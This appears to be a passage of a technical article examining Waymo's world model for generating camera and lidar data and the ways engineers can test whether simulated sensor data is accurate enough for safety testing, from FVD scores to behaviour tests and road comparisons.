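### Waymo's efficient variant

Waymo says a more efficient variant of its world model can simulate longer scenes with far less computation while staying highly realistic. Waymo shows four long simulations at four times normal speed. In them, the car gets around a stopped vehicle on a fast freeway, drives through a busy neighbourhood, passes motorcyclists on a steep street and encounters an SUV making a U-turn.

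The camera and lidar data in the clip of the Driver evading a wrong-way car come from what Waymo calls an "efficient real-time" version of the model. Waymo doesn't specify the number of cameras, the resolution or the processors it used, all of which affect whether a model can run in real time. Cosmos3-Nano-Sim-Auto also runs in real time, but only with few cameras and no lidar.

Waymo doesn't explain how it made the variant more efficient either. Genie 3 already generates its worlds frame by frame, so a switch to autoregressive generation probably doesn't explain the efficiency gain. The variant likely uses fewer denoising steps, but a smaller network, lower resolution or shorter memory would also reduce the computation.

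If Waymo did use distillation, NVIDIA's results suggest that engineers should check the lidar especially carefully, because it could get worse while the video still scores well. Waymo hasn't compared the lidar from its full and efficient models, and it doesn't say which model produced the scans in its interactive lidar viewers.

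## Testing whether the generated sensor data can be trusted

Waymo says its world model creates a "more rigorous safety benchmark" for the Driver. But if the generated data is wrong, a test can mislead engineers by raising a false alarm or giving them false confidence. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) use these terms in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review of 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving tests.

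In a **false alarm**, the Driver fails because of a fault in the simulation. Suppose a generated image shows a pedestrian 20 metres away, but the lidar returns come from 22 metres. If the Driver brakes late, engineers may look for a bug in the Driver that doesn't exist. If they respond by making the Driver rely less on lidar, they could make the real car drive worse.

False confidence comes from a simulation that is easier than reality. If simulated fog lets too many laser pulses through, the Driver may detect a pedestrian at 60 metres when a real scanner would get its first returns from that pedestrian at 30 metres. The Driver then passes the test, so nobody has a reason to investigate.

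As the Driver improves, false alarms make up a larger share of the failures in simulation. Suppose faulty data causes a failure in 1 of every 1,000 simulated drives. If the Driver's own mistakes cause failures in 1 of every 100 drives, about 91 per cent of the failures are real. If its mistakes cause failures in only 1 of every 10,000 drives, about 91 per cent are false alarms. A simulator that was accurate enough for an early version of the Driver may therefore not be accurate enough for a later one.

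Engineers can check for these errors in several ways, from scoring how realistic the data looks to comparing simulated results with results on the road. The checks below are ordered from weakest evidence to strongest. The stronger ones generally cost more and cover fewer situations.

### Realism scores

FID and FVD take little compute, but they score whole sets of images or videos, so they can't show whether any particular scene is right.

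Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Drive&Gen* with a Waymo model that generates driving video from a road map, boxes around road users, the car's own movement, the weather and the time of day. When the researchers withheld the boxes, the other vehicles appeared in very different places, but FVD hardly changed. It was 38.97 without the boxes and 39.89 with them (lower is better).

When the researchers generated night-time versions of the scenes, FVD rose to 493.37, although the videos looked about as realistic as before. Night driving was relatively rare in the real videos, so the higher score mostly reflected the different mix of scenes.

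A model could therefore leave out a stop sign, or move a pedestrian from the pavement into the road, without noticeably changing its score. Lidar scores have the same weakness if they compare only the overall distribution of points.

### Agreement between camera and lidar

If a pedestrian's lidar returns lie 2 metres too far away, the camera image and the lidar scan could each still look realistic. Scoring each sensor's realism separately wouldn't reveal the error, so engineers have to compare the image and the scan directly.

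Drawing the lidar points over the camera image, the obvious test, barely reveals errors in distance. If the camera is half a metre to one side of the lidar, moving the points from 20 to 22 metres away shifts them by only 0.13° in the image. A pedestrian half a metre wide spans 1.4° at 20 metres, so nearly all the points would still land on the pedestrian. Such an error could easily go unnoticed in the example pictures that Wang and colleagues give for Sensor2Sensor.

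A better test is to check whether any lidar points fall below the road surface. For sensors 2 metres above a flat road, the feet of a pedestrian 20 metres away are 5.7° below the horizon. A lidar return from the same direction at 22 metres would be about 20 centimetres under the road. Software could flag such points, though a hill or an inaccurate estimate of the road surface would make the check less reliable.

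Engineers can also use a separate network to estimate distances from the generated image and compare them with the generated lidar data, as Xie and colleagues did for X-Drive. However, a 10 per cent error in the network's estimate is 2 metres at a distance of 20 metres, as large as the fault the engineers are looking for. They would first have to run the same comparison on real recordings to measure how much disagreement the network itself causes.

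Camera and lidar data can agree perfectly and still be wrong. Suppose engineers place a pedestrian 15 metres ahead, but both the images and the lidar show them at 17. At 12 metres per second, the car needs 12 metres to stop, as in the earlier braking example. The Driver should have 0.25 seconds to react before the car must start braking, but the generated data gives it 0.42. It could therefore pass a test it would have failed with the pedestrian at the correct distance. Generating camera and lidar data jointly doesn't prevent this, because the connections between them can also spread a mistake from one to the other.

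### Perception models on real and generated data

Perception models turn sensor data into information about the scene, such as the positions of vehicles. Engineers can run a model trained on real data, without further training, on both a real recording and a generated copy of the same scene. If the generated data lacks something the model relies on, the results should differ.

Wang and colleagues did this for Sensor2Sensor with a vehicle detector for lidar scans and Panoptic-DeepLab, a network that labels the objects and surfaces in an image. They call the results on real and generated data comparable and say this confirms that the generated data is realistic. They show only example pictures and give no scores, so readers can't tell how often the detector missed a vehicle or found one that wasn't there.

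NVIDIA did report scores for its camera-only simulator. According to *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, in a test using 1,000 clips, a lane detector called LATR scored 0.828 out of 1 on video from the finished model, compared with 0.775 on an earlier version, before self-forcing. NVIDIA doesn't give the detector's score on real video of the same scenes, so the results show that the finished model is better than the earlier version, but not how close it is to reality.

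The finished model's vehicle detection score of 0.400 is also limited because the metric allows for errors in distance along the camera's line of sight. A version that penalises those errors gives 0.255. Judging distance from camera images is hard even with real video, so the difference doesn't necessarily come from the simulator. But a test of generated lidar should be stricter about distance, because measuring it is lidar's main purpose.

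A detector that scores higher on generated scans than on real ones may do so because the generated pedestrians have too many lidar returns and too little noise, which would give engineers false confidence. For testing, the detector should do equally well on both and miss the same objects. If it finds 90 of 100 pedestrians in each set of scans but misses a different ten each time, the totals match even though the results differ for 20 pedestrians.

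Detectors that process one scan at a time can also miss errors in movement. Suppose a parked van in the generated data shifts 15 centimetres in the same direction with every scan. The detector may still find the van in every scan, but at 10 scans per second the van appears to move at 1.5 metres per second, and the Driver might brake because the van seems to be pulling out.

### Comparing how a driving system behaves

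Differences in sensor data, whether small or large, don't always matter to a driving system. So *Drive&Gen* also describes a test of whether a driving model plans the same path from real and generated video. Waymo supported the research, and four of the paper's 14 authors later became key contributors to the world model.

The driving model in the test uses camera video to plan a path. Its plans vary from one attempt to the next, so a single plan from each video wouldn't be enough. The test, called the Behavior Permutation Test, works as follows:

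1. The driving model receives a real video and plans 10 paths.
2. It receives a generated video with the same road, traffic, weather and time of day, and plans 10 more.
3. The researchers measure the distance between the two groups of paths.
4. They shuffle all 20 paths into two random groups of 10 and measure the distance again. They repeat this 1,000 times.
5. The generated video fails if fewer than 5 per cent of the random splits produce a larger distance than the original one.

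If τᵢ is a path planned from the real video and τⱼ one planned from the generated video, the distance is

T = (1/20) · Σᵢ minⱼ ‖τᵢ − τⱼ‖ + (1/20) · Σⱼ minᵢ ‖τᵢ − τⱼ‖

This metric is a Chamfer distance between paths instead of points, so it compares each path only with its closest match in the other group. If the driving model sometimes goes left around an obstacle and sometimes right, the generated video can still pass the test as long as both choices appear in both groups of paths.

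The researchers ran the test on 5,000 scenes. The table also gives the average distance, over five seconds, between the planned path and the one the car took.

| Video | FVD (lower is better) | Planning error (lower is better) | Scenes that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | – | 0.75 | – |
| Generated, same conditions | 39.89 | 0.86 | 69.6% |
| Generated, without boxes for road users | 38.97 | 1.12 | 55.3% |
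| Generated, changed to rain | 151.25 | 0.87 | 69.3% |
| Generated, changed to night | 493.37 | 0.88 | 67.7% |

Removing the boxes lowered the pass rate and raised the planning error but hardly changed FVD. Changing the weather or the time of day had little effect on the plans. The behaviour test is more useful than FVD for testing a simulator.

The generated videos passed the test 69.6 per cent of the time, so *Drive&Gen* is generous in describing the driving model's response to real and generated video as broadly similar. Perfect copies would fail 5 per cent of the time by chance, but these videos failed 30.4 per cent of the time, so at least 27 per cent of the scenes must have contained a difference that affected the driving model. The true share could be higher, because 10 paths from each video aren't always enough to detect a small change.

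The test is also easy to pass in scenes where the other traffic doesn't affect the plan. More than half of the scenes passed even without the boxes, with vehicles in the wrong places. On a quiet street, the driving model may plan to follow its lane whether or not a generated pedestrian is on the correct part of the pavement. The error would matter only if the pedestrian stepped into the road.

These results don't measure the quality of the Waymo World Model. The *Drive&Gen* generator isn't based on Genie 3. Its videos are only 1.7 seconds long and 128 × 128 pixels, and it doesn't generate lidar. The driving model planned a path but never acted on it. *Drive&Gen* states that the test doesn't assess physical realism or road safety.

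The researchers also trained the driving model further on real video and a million generated videos, which reduced its planning error on real scenes from 0.755 to 0.733. Further training on real video alone reduced it to 0.747. Generated data can be useful for training even if some scenes are wrong, but one wrong scene can change the result of a safety test.

In a closed loop, small differences between a drive and its simulated copy can grow. If the Driver brakes 0.2 seconds later in the copy, a car travelling at 12 metres per second starts braking 2.4 metres farther along the road, and the two drives diverge from there. Engineers would have to compare several runs to tell a fault in the simulator from normal variation.

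Random variation can also make a software update look better than it is. Suppose the old and new versions of the Driver both collide in 10 per cent of runs of one scene. If engineers run each version once, there is a 9 per cent chance that the old one collides and the new one doesn't, and they may wrongly conclude that the update fixed the problem. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 200 papers on world models, found little comparable evidence on whether the models produce the same result when researchers repeat a run with the same inputs and random settings.

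Dash2Sim checks for false alarms using dashcam videos of drives without incidents. Ghosh and colleagues replayed each driver's path through the reconstructed scene and scored it. A good simulator should give these drives a good score, so if it reports a collision, something in the reconstruction, the map or the scoring rules must be wrong. The check can't detect when a simulator makes driving look safer than it is, because leaving out half the traffic would make a collision even less likely.

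All these comparisons require a real drive. Engineers can compare the Driver's behaviour on an ordinary street with its behaviour in a simulated copy, but they probably have no recording of it meeting an elephant. The test with withheld objects described earlier would help check the sensor data in such cases, but not the Driver's response.

### Predicting results on the road

The most direct check is to use simulation to predict the result of a test, run the same test in the real world and compare the two results. This is expensive and uncommon. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 107 compared sensor data or perception results, but only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 50 used real scenes, sensors and vehicle control as their reference and included experiments with a physical vehicle or other hardware.

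*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi and Flores Valdez, 2025) tests two driving systems in software simulation, with a physical car connected to a simulation, in mixed reality and entirely in the real world. The physical car is a small-scale model with a camera and lidar. Comparing results across these settings can help locate a problem. For example, if a failure appears only after the physical car replaces the simulated one, the generated images are unlikely to be the cause. However, results from a small indoor car may not carry over to a full-size car on a public road.

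The simulated car's movement can be wrong even if the sensor data is right. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compares a simulated vehicle with a real one in the same turning manoeuvre. The simulated vehicle turned at up to 208° per second, while the real one reached 40° per second. The simulation also produced accelerations of about 4.9 times gravity, which is more than any tyre can produce on asphalt. Stunt driving is an extreme case, but emergency braking and swerving also depend on tyre grip. If the simulated car stops too quickly on a snowy bridge, the test will be too easy for the Driver, even if the snow looks realistic.

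Comparing overall failure rates isn't enough either. Suppose the Driver would fail in 10 of 1,000 real scenes. A simulator that missed six of those failures and added six false ones would still show 10, but engineers would spend time investigating failures that wouldn't happen in the real scenes and overlook six that would.

In NVIDIA's closed-loop comparison, the simulators OmniDreams and NuRec ranked four driving programs in the same order. If all 24 possible orders were equally likely, two simulators would agree by chance about 4 per cent of the time, so the agreement is probably not a coincidence. But the programs could still fail in different ways or at different rates in the two simulators.

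Engineers can use a large fleet to directly test a simulator's predictions about common situations. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the Driver fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters of a certain kind, they need about 3,000 encounters of that kind without a failure. Waymo's cars could collect that many encounters with pedestrians stepping into the road, but they are very unlikely to collect that many with tornadoes.

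Staged tests can cover some of the situations in between. Waymo could record what the simulator predicts when a pedestrian dummy moves 25, 20 and 15 metres ahead of a car, then run the same tests on a closed track. The comparison should include when the Driver detects the dummy, when it brakes and whether it stops in time. A close match would justify more trust in similar simulations, but a simulator that is accurate for a dummy on a dry track could still get flood water wrong.

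Waymo's safety record doesn't settle whether the generated sensor data can be trusted. An independent study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars and 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). But on 5 November 2026, three of the company's cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and the company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026).

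We can't tell whether simulation contributed to the low crash rate or the construction incident, because there is no public evidence of which situations Waymo had simulated beforehand, which simulator it used, or how the Driver did in them. Waymo's cars may have entered the closure because nobody had simulated a similar one, because the simulation was too easy, or for a reason unrelated to simulation.

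### Objections to testing with invented scenes

Waymo announced the model without benchmark results or an outside evaluation. It probably has internal results, since it thanks the model's key contributors for "research, engineering and evaluation", and it may have good reasons to keep some of them private, such as protecting its technology. But outsiders can't judge a simulator from selected clips, so the claim of a more rigorous benchmark remains unproven.

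Wang and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the world model, write in the Sensor2Sensor paper that scenes invented from scratch often contain physically implausible movement and unrealistic sensor data, which makes them unsuitable for validating a driving system. Their solution is to convert real dashcam footage instead, although their model still has to invent whatever the camera didn't record.

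The paper doesn't test the Waymo World Model, and the works it cites for this criticism generate test scenarios from text. Genie 3's video training may have made invented scenes more plausible, but Waymo hasn't published measurements of any improvement.

*From Generation to Simulation* explains that plausibility is hard to guarantee because a generative model produces what is likely given its training data, so a video can look excellent and still be physically impossible. Engineers could reject some impossible scenes automatically. For example, a pedestrian who moves 2 metres between scans, at 10 scans per second, is moving at 20 metres per second, faster than any person can run. Checks like this wouldn't catch behaviour that is unrealistic but physically possible, such as a driver never giving way.

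Scoring a test can also be difficult. In a conventional simulator, software can look up the exact position of every object and calculate whether the car hit one. Of the 163 systems in *From Generation to Simulation*, only six let other software look up the state of named objects or their physical properties during a run. If engineers create an elephant with a text prompt, there may be no record of exactly where it is.

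A detector could estimate the elephant's position from the generated lidar, but if the lidar is wrong, the estimated position will be too. Engineers can avoid some of this uncertainty by specifying objects through scene layout, but they would still have to check that the model put the objects in the right place. Waymo hasn't explained how it decides whether the Driver has hit a generated object.

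A final objection is that even a perfect simulator **doesn't tell engineers which rare events to simulate**. To estimate the risk on the road, they also need to know how often each event occurs:

risk per mile = Σₛ p(s) · f(s)

Here p(s) is how often event s occurs per mile, and f(s) is the probability that the Driver fails when s occurs. A good simulator can estimate f(s), but p(s) has to come from real-world data.

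Suppose a car encounters a tornado once in a billion miles and fails in one of every ten encounters. It encounters a construction closure once in a thousand miles and fails in one of every ten thousand encounters. With these invented numbers, construction closures cause a thousand times as many failures per mile as tornadoes. The estimated total risk is the sum of the failure rates for each simulated event, so it will be too low if it leaves out events that nobody thought to simulate.

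The best reply is that engineers can collect events from crash reports, the fleet's own near misses and dashcam videos, then use the simulator to vary them, rather than rely on their imagination. The simulator can be useful for this even if it isn't accurate enough to prove that the Driver is safe, because engineers can investigate each failure and discard the false alarms. But dashcam collections contain too many unusual drives to show how common the events are, so engineers would still need ordinary driving records to estimate p(s).
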